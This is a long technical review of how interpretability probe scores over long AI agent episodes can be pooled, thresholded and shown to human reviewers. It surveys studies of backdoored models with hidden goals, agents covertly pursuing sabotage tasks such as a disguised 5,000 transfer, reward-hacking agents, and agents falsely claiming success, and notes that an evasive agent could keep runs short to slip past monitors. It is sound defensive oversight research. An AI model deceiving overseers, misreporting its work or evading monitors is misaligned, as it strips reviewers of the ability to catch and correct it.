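# Presenting interpretability probe scores over long agent episodes to human reviewers

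## Probe scores, agent episodes and the people who review them

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and returns a score for one concept, such as deception or rule-breaking. Companies increasingly run language models as agents, which do tasks on their own by calling tools (a terminal, a browser, a payment system) and reading the results. A probe can score every word an agent writes, so a single run may produce thousands of scores. A reviewer then has a few minutes to decide whether anything went wrong. Presenting probe scores means turning them into something the reviewer can act on, such as an alarm or a marked passage in a transcript.

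Probes and human reviewers have mostly been studied separately. Machine-learning researchers have measured how well probes separate harmful runs from harmless ones, while other researchers have measured how people respond to alarms and how well they judge agent transcripts. No controlled study seems to have shown reviewers probe scores from long agent runs and recorded their decisions. The experiments in this section test probes and text-reading monitors against labels supplied by experimenters or other models, so they provide no direct evidence about reviewers.

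### Activations, probes and SAE features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of sabotage by probing models whose activations were between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers long.

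No single number in the vector stands for deception. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, d is its length, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the sigmoid function. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on data in which exactly half the examples contained a falsehood. Where harmful behaviour is rare, a score of 0.95 from such a probe does not mean a 95% chance of harm, although a reviewer could easily read it that way.

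To find the probe's weights, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the language model on them, save the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until the scores match the labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. The training set can be very small. In a 2024 post on "defection probes", Anthropic used models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt implied a certain year. The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. This separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC (defined below) of 99.3%. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and the researchers suspected that the artificial training had made the trigger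 unusually easy to detect, so the result may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

Probes are appealing partly because they need little extra compute. As Tillman and Mossing (2025) point out in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, a probe can reuse the computation that produced the model's output, whereas a second model that reads the transcript has to do its own. A team at Google has also added probes to production deployments of Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

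Some probes are more elaborate than the formula above. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs, from linear probes with about 12,000 parameters on their smallest model to a small transformer with nearly seven million. They also asked the model a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answers "No." and "Yes." themselves, and took the difference between the two probe scores, which gives one score per action. The non-linear probes in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instead score each token of a model's reasoning, which gives a continuous curve.

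A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a similar kind of number. It is a second neural network, which researchers train without labels to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of directions while using only a few at a time. The one that Tillman and Mossing trained on a version of GPT-4o had about 512,000 directions, of which about 64 were active on an average token. Each direction is an SAE feature. Researchers look at the text on which a feature is active, give it a name such as "insecure code", and can then use its activation like a probe score. Unlike a probe, which is trained on labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, an SAE finds the directions first, and researchers then have to work out what they mean. The name on a feature is therefore an interpretation and may be wrong.

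### What a score stands for

A high probe score means that an activation resembles those of the positive training examples along one direction. Intent to deceive is only one possible cause of that resemblance. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two published deception probes on responses that were false but harmless: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor reciting a line. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these as deceptive. They gave fewer false alarms, below 36%, when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other 4%, although both were supposed to measure the same thing. Gupta and colleagues limit the finding to these two probes on one Llama model.

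The two probes were trained on different data, which seems to matter a great deal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and reports that they differ most in the make-up of their training sets, and that some probes their developers present as deception probes are in effect lie detectors. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggests that probes trained on narrow pairs of examples rely on hedging, shorter responses and changes of register, and that more varied training data can overcome this reliance on style. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect intent. They train on statements that contradict something already established in the context, which is a narrower target but one they can label.

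Some evidence on how much a probe score adds to the transcript comes from *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares monitors trained on activations from a model's original run with monitors trained on activations from the same model rereading a reworded or reformatted copy of the text. Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of the copies. These monitors were fine-tuned additions to the model and far more flexible than a linear probe, so the figure is only a rough guide to how linear probes would behave. Still, if most of the signal survives a rereading, a reviewer may be able to find what triggered the score in the text.

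Sometimes the transcript will contain nothing that explains a high score. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. Low scores need care too, because a probe run at the wrong moment can miss a real fault. The same researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, their probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free-tier users, with whom the model behaved normally. The researchers tentatively suggest that the hidden goal belongs to a persona that was inactive in the free-tier conversations.

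### The agent episode

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. Its transcript is a sequence of steps, each containing the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result. In one test episode from Hollinsworth and colleagues, a user just back from a holiday in Cabo asks the agent to repay friends. The experimenters had also given the agent a hidden task. At step 32, the agent schedules a transfer of 5,000 to an outside account under the subject "Cabo trip - resort fees". In the transcript, this transfer looks much like the payments the user asked for.

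The episode comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of test scenarios that pair an ordinary task with a secret one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used BashArena, a larger collection of the same kind. By their step counts, episodes averaged roughly 24 to 94 steps, depending on the agent and the environment. Some were much longer, and in a few harmless runs of the model Nemotron-3 Ultra, the transcript exceeded a context window of 262,144 tokens, or about 200,000 English words. Agents on bigger jobs can take hundreds of steps.

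Most of that text is harmless, but much of it concerns dangerous things. An agent repairing a server reads about passwords, malware and security holes as part of legitimate work. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as a text monitor on SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's safety filter blocked the monitor on about 5% of one agent's harmless steps, mostly for cyber content. Their probes had a related problem on BashArena, giving false alarms on long episodes until the researchers asked a more specific follow-up question.

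A step can also be hard to judge out of context. Hollinsworth and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, label each step from that step alone. When asked the same question again, it kept at least 95% of its labels. When given the full transcript up to that step, it kept 83% on a representative sample from SHADE-Arena and only 52% on a set of hard cases, mostly because it could now judge steps it had first called undecidable. A reviewer who sees only the flagged step probably has the same difficulty, and one who reads everything before it has little time left for other episodes.

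Automated monitors can also become less accurate as episodes get longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns, and two of seven text monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this. These monitors were language models reading transcripts, so probes may have the same problem, but the tests did not measure it. Hollinsworth and colleagues show one episode in which a probe's score crosses the alarm level exactly where the hidden task begins. A curve like that would help reviewers, but one example is not enough to estimate how often they would see it.

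### Counting right and wrong alarms

A system that raises alarms can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table shows the term for each, with invented counts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless episodes | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All episodes | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all episodes that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful episodes that raise an alarm, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes that raise one, here 99 in 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 8 in 107, or about 7%. Reviewers experience precision most directly, as how often an alarm on their screen turns out to be real.

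Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same detector were run on 500 harmful and 500 harmless episodes, still flagging 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, it would raise 400 real alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. A test set in which half the episodes are harmful therefore makes a detector look far more useful to reviewers than it will be in a deployment where harm is rare.

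Researchers most often report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC needs no alarm threshold and ignores the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but rather poor at predicting what a reviewer will see. On BashArena, one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger probes had an AUROC of 0.980, and a text monitor built on Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.976. But when the researchers set each threshold so that 1% of harmless steps raised an alarm, the probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards, and the text monitor flagged 35%.

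These last rates are per step. An episode of 50 steps has 50 chances for a false alarm, so a rate of 1% per step can mean a much higher rate per episode. A reported false-alarm rate is close to useless unless readers know whether it is per step or per episode.

### Monitoring during the run and afterwards

Online monitoring checks an agent's actions while it works and can stop the agent before the transfer at step 32 goes out. Offline monitoring checks actions after they have taken effect. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use offline monitoring on their internal agents. Monitors flag suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers judge the flagged activity and choose a response.

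An online monitor has to produce a result within moments, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Offline monitoring can be slower, and a slower and more expensive model can check the results, but the agent may already have done damage by then. Probes suit both, because the score is available almost as soon as the model has processed the token. Human reviewers mostly work offline, since nobody can spend fifteen minutes approving every tool call. However, an online alarm may halt an agent partway through an episode, and a reviewer then has to judge the incomplete episode.

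Either kind of monitor helps only where it runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a pilot assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents. The paper also notes that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to OpenAI's models attacking the company Hugging Face. Developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor.

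### From token score to verdict

The steps from activation to decision usually come in the same order. The probe produces token scores, and a pooling rule combines them into one score for each step and one for the episode. The developer uses a calibration set, a group of episodes kept out of training, to set a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm. A second-stage filter, usually a more expensive model, may reread the flagged episodes and discard some. The remaining episodes may exceed the review capacity, which is the number of episodes that reviewers can read in a day. The system groups related alarms, rates their urgency and marks the suspicious passages on the transcript. A reviewer then reads some or all of the transcript and gives a verdict, which may be to dismiss the alarm, escalate it or ask for more information. A developer can test how reliable those verdicts are by adding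 seeded transcripts, which contain a known fault, to the queue.

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented company. Its agents complete 10,000 episodes a day of 50 steps each, or 500,000 steps. Ten of the episodes are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Five reviewers each read 22 episodes a day at 15 minutes apiece, so each reads for five and a half hours and the team covers 110 episodes. Fifty steps is within the range of averages in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, but the base rate is just a round number.

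A reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on a 50-step episode has 18 seconds per step, and 110 episodes are 1.1% of the day's total. If the reviewers picked episodes at random, they would come across a harmful one about every nine days, and roughly 90 harmful episodes would occur in that time.

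## Combining token scores into one score per step and per episode

A 50-step episode in which the agent writes 400 tokens per step produces 20,000 token scores, but an alarm compares a single number with a threshold. A pooling rule combines the scores into that number. Developers can pool first over the tokens in each step and then over the steps in the episode, and can use a different rule each time. For example, averaging the token scores within each step reduces the effect of a single odd word, and then taking the highest step score keeps one bad action from being averaged out by dozens of good ones.

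The rule for combining scores matters to reviewers because it determines which episodes rank highest. Only some rules preserve where in the episode a high score came from. The evidence on these rules comes from testing monitors against known labels, not from reviewers' decisions. Most of the tests used single prompts and responses, and two used agent episodes.

Developers also have to choose which tokens to pool. Tool results, such as a server log full of malware names, may raise a probe's score even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Leaving them out avoids this, but discards anything the probe might have detected while the agent read them. Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up question avoids token pooling, but developers still have to combine the resulting scores over the episode.

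### The rules, worked on two short episodes

Take two invented episodes of ten steps, with one score per step:

- Series A: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1
- Series B: 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4

Series A has one spike at step 4. Series B rises at step 3 and stays up, but never goes above 0.5. In the table, s₁ to s_n are the scores in order.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Place to look |
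|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | s_n | 0.10 | 0.40 | None |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_n) / n | 0.19 | 0.38 | None |
| Maximum | largest sᵢ | 0.90 | 0.50 | One step |
| Mean of the top 3 | sum of the three largest sᵢ, divided by 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Three steps, possibly far apart |
| Maximum of a 3-step rolling mean | largest (sᵢ₋₂ + sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ) / 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Three steps in a row |
| Attention-weighted mean | a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n | depends on the weights | depends on the weights | Steps with large weights |
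| Cumulative sum, k = 0.3 | peak of Wᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ − k), with W₀ = 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | A stretch with a starting point |

Only the maximum ranks series A first, but the top-3 mean and the rolling mean would too if they averaged two scores instead of three. Series A would then get 0.55 and series B 0.50. Choosing the window length therefore amounts to guessing how long the misconduct will last.

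The cumulative sum (CUSUM) comes from industrial quality control. At each step, it adds the new score to a running total W, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets W to zero if it would go negative. In series A, W jumps to 0.6 at step 4 and is back at zero by step 7. In series B, W goes 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2. With a threshold of 0.8, only series B raises an alarm, at step 7. W last left zero at step 3, which is an estimate of when the trouble began.

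Setting the allowance k to 0.45 flips the order again, because series A then peaks at 0.45 and series B at only 0.20. If k is below the typical harmless score, W climbs in every episode and the rule ends up measuring length. For example, with harmless steps at 0.1 and k at 0.05, W reaches 2.5 after 50 steps and 5 after 100. A workable k lies between the average harmless score and the average harmful one.

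Attention-weighted pooling learns how much weight to give each token. The probe uses a second list of weights, q, to give token i the share aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ), where hᵢ is the token's activation. Because the shares depend on the activations, the pooled score can't be calculated from the table's scores alone. If step 4 of series A had ten times the weight of every other step, the pooled score would be (10 × 0.9 + 1.0) / 19, or about 0.53, compared with 0.19 for the plain mean.

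The combined score also depends on whether pooling comes before or after the sigmoid, which turns a probe's raw total into a score. Suppose one token has a raw total of 20 and nine others have −2 each. Averaging first gives 0.2, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.55. Applying the sigmoid first and then averaging gives a score of 0.21. When one token is extreme, a mean of raw totals can behave almost like a maximum.

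### Matching the rule to the misconduct

The maximum suits episodes with a single suspect act among many innocent ones, such as the transfer of 5,000 at step 32 of the Cabo episode. That transfer would barely change a mean over the episode. The maximum also gives the reviewer one step to open first, but a single outlier is enough to raise an alarm.

The cumulative sum is better suited to an agent that copies a customer database a few rows at a time, or makes every progress report slightly misleading, because no single step would stand out. A rolling mean suits misconduct that lasts for a few steps or sentences, and a top-k mean suits several bad acts spread across the run. The plain mean works when the misconduct runs through the whole episode, such as when the agent adopts a false identity from the start. But in one test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, mean pooling gave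 a high AUROC but no detections. Using only the last score is useful mainly for the agent's closing report, where the agent may claim to have finished work that it has not done.

A developer who does not know what kind of misconduct to expect could use both a maximum and a cumulative sum, since they take little compute once the token scores exist. But each extra rule adds false alarms, so the thresholds would have to be stricter than for either rule alone.

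### Why probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones

The strongest evidence that pooling matters comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, and then tested them on very long prompts. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among several code repositories. The long harmless prompts, built similarly from ordinary coding requests, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

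The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of long harmless prompts flagged. The unit is one prompt.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
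| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails through dilution. If 200 harmful tokens score 0.9 and everything else scores 0.1, the mean is 0.26 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.1002 for one of 900,000. Attention weighting delays the problem without removing it. Add 990 harmless steps to series A, keep the tenfold weight on step 4, and the pooled score falls from 0.53 to 0.11. (The paper at one point describes the attention probe as flagging too much on long inputs, but its own results show the opposite.)

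Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but it raises more false alarms on longer text because each extra token could score high by chance. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance. The MultiMax probe, which has several scoring directions called heads, takes the highest value for each head and adds them up. One version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

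The researchers selected a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. Their rolling-mean probe computes an attention-weighted mean inside each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. Text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute a window's score, and a single odd token has less influence than it would under a pure maximum. The researchers also searched through about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. The two designs they kept both used something close to a maximum. The better one performed about as well as the rolling-mean probe, and the difference was not statistically significant.

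Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, so the architecture can handle long inputs, but this training took 22 times as much compute. On twelve text-classification datasets where the training and test texts were similar, the attention probe did about as well with its usual weighted mean as with any of the alternatives. The choice of rule seems to matter most when episodes are much longer than the training examples, which is likely for agents.

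The researchers set every threshold on short prompts, so the mean scores could still have contained information despite a 99% miss rate. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks. The probes also read only what users sent to the model, whereas an agent monitor has to judge what the model did. The closest test to an agent episode used synthetic conversations that turned malicious over several turns. The rolling-mean probe missed 26% of these attacks. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

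### Scores over a model's reasoning

An agent's step often begins with a long passage of reasoning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* suggests that reading a probe only at the end of this passage works badly, though it could save effort. The researchers used activations on the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. Across seven reasoning models and four ways of making training data, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling. The last-token score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so reading the probe one token earlier or later could reverse the verdict.

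These figures replace an earlier claim, in the conference abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, that mean pooling collapsed to nearly random performance. The researchers later traced that result to rounding. They had run the mean-pooled probe in bfloat16, a compact number format common in language models. The probe's internal totals were in the thousands, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 or more apart. The difference that decided the verdict was only about 1, so rounding erased it. Mean pooling worked in a more precise format. Developers who run probes inside a low-precision production system could make the same mistake without noticing.

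The remaining 0.012 gap between the mean and the maximum may have little to do with pooling, because the maximum-pooled probe was a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, while the mean and last-token probes were simpler statistical classifiers. On the two Gemma models, with one kind of training data, the mean was ahead by about 0.09. The mean and last-token probes used the same kind of classifier, so the difference between them is easier to attribute to pooling.

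The maximum in this study is also less useful for finding a passage than a maximum over token scores would be. The probe takes the highest value of each number in an intermediate vector across tokens before it computes a score. Different numbers can peak at different tokens, so the score may not come from any single token. MultiMax has the same drawback when its heads select different tokens. To find a passage to read, a reviewer needs either a rule that combines the token scores themselves or a running version of the probe, whose score can be traced token by token.

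The paper's main proposal is to use the whole curve, which it calls a probe trajectory. The researchers computed features of each curve, such as its average, final level, largest fall and how often it crossed its own mean, and trained a second classifier on them. This classifier beat the original probe in 89 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and was significantly worse in 14. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak, averaging 0.217 in the 34 combinations where it had scored below 0.70.

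The curve helped less in the cases where reading the text is least reliable. Among 508 harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning, the original probe caught 38% and the curve classifier 42%, with 5% of safe responses flagged, and the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative feature of the curve also depended on the type of problem. For harmful responses it was the level at which the curve settled, while for mistakes in mathematics it was how much the curve fluctuated. Reviewers who learned to read one probe's curves would probably have to learn to read another's from scratch.

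### Adding up evidence across an agent's steps

The best test of the cumulative sum on agent episodes comes from *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), though it does not use activations. *CURA* monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed 71. In 64 of those failures, it ended by claiming success, so its own reports were of little help in detecting failures.

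The monitor reads six signals at each step, all visible from outside the model:

- how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's timing, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs
- the number of tokens the agent produced
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
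- how new the current screen is

Kumar and colleagues convert each signal into standard deviations from its usual level, set its sign so that higher means riskier, and add the signals together. They feed the total into a cumulative sum with k = 0.5. They set thresholds using only successful runs, to try to keep false alarms under a chosen limit. The detection rate refers to failed tasks rather than harmful episodes, and the lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run.

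| Limit on false alarms, per episode | Actual false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

Looser limits catch more failures but with less warning, probably because the extra failures include shorter runs and runs where the evidence builds up late. When the researchers repeated the test on successful runs not used to set the threshold, detection rates fell to 24%, 41% and 56%.

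Much of this could be due to length, since failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones. After the fact, the agent's output token count alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.802. The monitor's fuller set of signals reached 0.828, which was not significantly better. During the run, the cumulative sum had more of an advantage at the 10% limit, where it caught 41% of failures, against 34% both for a cumulative sum of token counts and for an alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps. At the 5% limit, token counts did slightly better, with 27% against 24%. Developers who accumulate probe scores over long episodes should run the same comparison, because a monitor that mainly detects long episodes can seem to detect failures quite well.

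The alarm came early enough to be useful, at least to another model. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, an alarm triggered a call to Claude Opus 5, which read the plan and the recent steps and corrected the agent. This happened on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. When a stronger planner handled all 70 from the start, 23 also succeeded. No human took part, and the two arrangements differed in more than the alarm, so the result is weak evidence of what a reviewer could do with the same warning.

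The misses are consistent with the arithmetic. At the 10% limit, the monitor caught 61% of failures in tasks that spanned several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks, where failed runs typically ended quickly with a confident claim. Deliberate misconduct may well look more like these short, confident failures. Kumar and colleagues make no claim about agents that try to evade the monitor, and they note that such an agent could keep its runs short and avoid the telltale phrases.

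Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict the type of failure from these signals, but the results were close to chance. A reviewer would therefore receive an alarm and an approximate time, with no explanation of what went wrong. In the invented company with 10,000 episodes a day, even a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would produce about 240 false alarms a day, more than twice what its five reviewers can read. When the researchers replaced the agent's planner with a stronger model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

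### Adjusting a score to what the agent can do

A pooled score is usually the same whether or not the agent has an opportunity to misbehave. An agent inclined to cheat on a test may have no way to cheat for twenty steps, then reach a step where it can choose its own grader. A developer might therefore combine the probe score with facts about the situation, such as whether the agent can cheat at that step.

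In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) combined token scores into step-level features for agents trained to varying degrees to reward-hack, meaning to earn a high score without doing the intended task. In their main environment, a text-based household game, they added actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming that the task was complete. They scored every reasoning token with a classifier built on SAE features and summarised each step in five numbers: the mean, the last value, the mean of the final 20% of tokens, the change from early to late tokens, and the slope at the end. They did the same for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. They also included context such as the step's position in the episode, the previous action and whether a cheating action was available. They then used logistic regression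 on all these features to predict whether the next action would be bad.

Whether adding entropy and context to the activation scores helped depended on which actions counted as bad. For a broad category that included invalid and unhelpful actions, activation scores alone were hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.565, and adding entropy and context raised this to 0.667. For explicit cheating, activation scores alone reached 0.769, and the full combination was slightly worse at 0.756. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of cheating actions with activation scores alone and 60% with the full combination. When precision was averaged over all thresholds, the full combination matched activation scores alone, and activation scores plus entropy did slightly better. With only 184 cheating actions in the data, these differences may be noise.

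Wilhelm and Kao conclude that activation scores need context, though their results support this better for clumsy or unhelpful actions than for the misconduct a safety reviewer is looking for. Stronger evidence comes from their finding that the agent trained only on reward-hacking examples had the highest average activation score, yet an agent trained on an even mix of harmless and reward-hacking examples cheated more often, in 45% of its actions. A reviewer who ranked the two by average score would have first checked the agent that cheated less.

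Adjusting a score for context also makes it harder to explain. A high adjusted score can mean that the model's activations resemble cheating, that the model was uncertain, or that cheating was possible at that step. Only the first comes from the probe, and a reviewer who sees just the total cannot tell which of the three raised it.

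## Setting the alarm threshold

Once every episode has a single score, the developer must choose the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful episodes but sends reviewers more harmless ones. The evidence on this choice comes from arithmetic, statistical theory and tests of monitors against known labels. None of the studies in this section measured how reviewers coped with the alarms.

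### Precision and the base rate

Suppose the invented company sets its threshold so that 1% of harmless episodes raise an alarm, and the probe detects 70% of harmful ones. The day's 9,990 harmless episodes produce about 100 false alarms, and the ten harmful episodes produce 7 real ones. Reviewers see about 107 alarms, just under their capacity of 110, and 6.5% of these alarms are real. A reviewer who reads 22 flagged episodes in a day will find one or two harmful ones.

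With b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate per episode, the general formula is:

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The table keeps D at 70% and F at 1%, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Harmful episodes a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 88.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 99 | 41.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
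| 0.01% | 1 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an episode is harmful by D/F, which is 70 in every row. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds go from 1 to 999 to 70 to 999, or about 1 to 14. For half of all alarms to be real, D/F would have to be 999. If detection stayed at 70%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.07%, or seven false alarms a day.

Better detection alone improves precision only slightly. A probe that caught all ten harmful episodes, with the false-alarm rate still at 1%, would have a precision of 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate and leaving detection at 70% would raise precision to 12.3%. Developers also seldom know the base rate, but they can measure the false-alarm rate using only harmless episodes. Partly for these reasons, most methods for setting thresholds start from a limit on false alarms.

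### How false alarms add up over an episode

A monitor that can stop an agent has to check the score after every step. If every harmless step has probability p of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, an episode of n steps passes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per episode is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of steps, 39.5% of harmless 50-step episodes will have at least one. Each day, the company would have about 3,950 harmless episodes with an alarm, 36 times what its reviewers can read. For 100-step episodes, the share would be 63%. To keep it at 1% for 50-step episodes, the developer needs a per-step rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/50), about 0.02%, or one false alarm in 5,000 steps.

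Steps in the same episode are rarely independent, though. An agent removing malware from a server may score high at every step, while an agent booking flights never does. If the same 1% of harmless episodes raise an alarm at every step and the others never raise one, the episode rate is also 1%. If no episode has more than one false alarm, the episode rate is 50%. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the step rate alone only places the episode rate between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). Collecting more steps does not narrow that range.

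Dividing the episode limit by the number of steps keeps the episode's false alarm rate within that limit, however the steps are related. For the company, this gives 1% / 50 = 0.02%, almost exactly the figure for independent steps. But where false alarms cluster in a few episodes, this threshold is stricter than necessary and causes the probe to miss harmful episodes.

A better approach is to count by episode from the start. The developer runs the monitor over each harmless calibration episode, records the highest value it reaches, and sets the threshold on those maxima. The threshold then accounts for episode length and dependence between steps. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, shows how much this matters in simulations of methods that search a series for a sudden change. With thresholds meant for one fixed point, between 4% and 6% of unchanged series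 raised a false alarm at that point. Using the same thresholds at all 73 candidate points raised this to between 30% and 51%, and setting them on the maxima brought it back to between 4% and 6%. If the 73 points had been independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 98% of the series would have raised one, so dependence removed much of the inflation but left far too many alarms.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested eight language models on finding mistakes in 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions, of which 130 had a correct answer and no error. In one condition, the model saw a solution one step at a time, and flagging any step flagged the whole solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions this way, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. A sufficiently accurate monitor can therefore check every step without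 overwhelming reviewers with false alarms.

Checking step by step did not catch more errors. The monitors missed 42% of the flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they read the whole solution at once. Judging from the average accuracy figures, they flagged about 35% of error-free solutions under either method, so false alarms built up mainly in the weaker monitors. Monitors checking step by step also could not see the later steps, so it is hard to attribute any difference to repeated checking alone. These monitors read text and had no calibrated threshold, and a developer could have made the weaker ones stricter.

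### Certifying a threshold with harmless episodes

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the calibration set may give 3% on new episodes simply because the calibration set was small. A certified threshold comes with a stated confidence that the true false alarm rate is below a chosen limit.

The simplest version uses the highest score among m harmless calibration episodes as the threshold. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the true false-alarm rate of this threshold were above 5%, all m episodes would have had to score in the lower 95% of the harmless distribution. The probability of that is at most 0.95^m. Once m reaches 59, this probability is below 5%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the limit holds. In general, for a limit α and an accepted risk of error δ:

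m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms, per episode | Harmless episodes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

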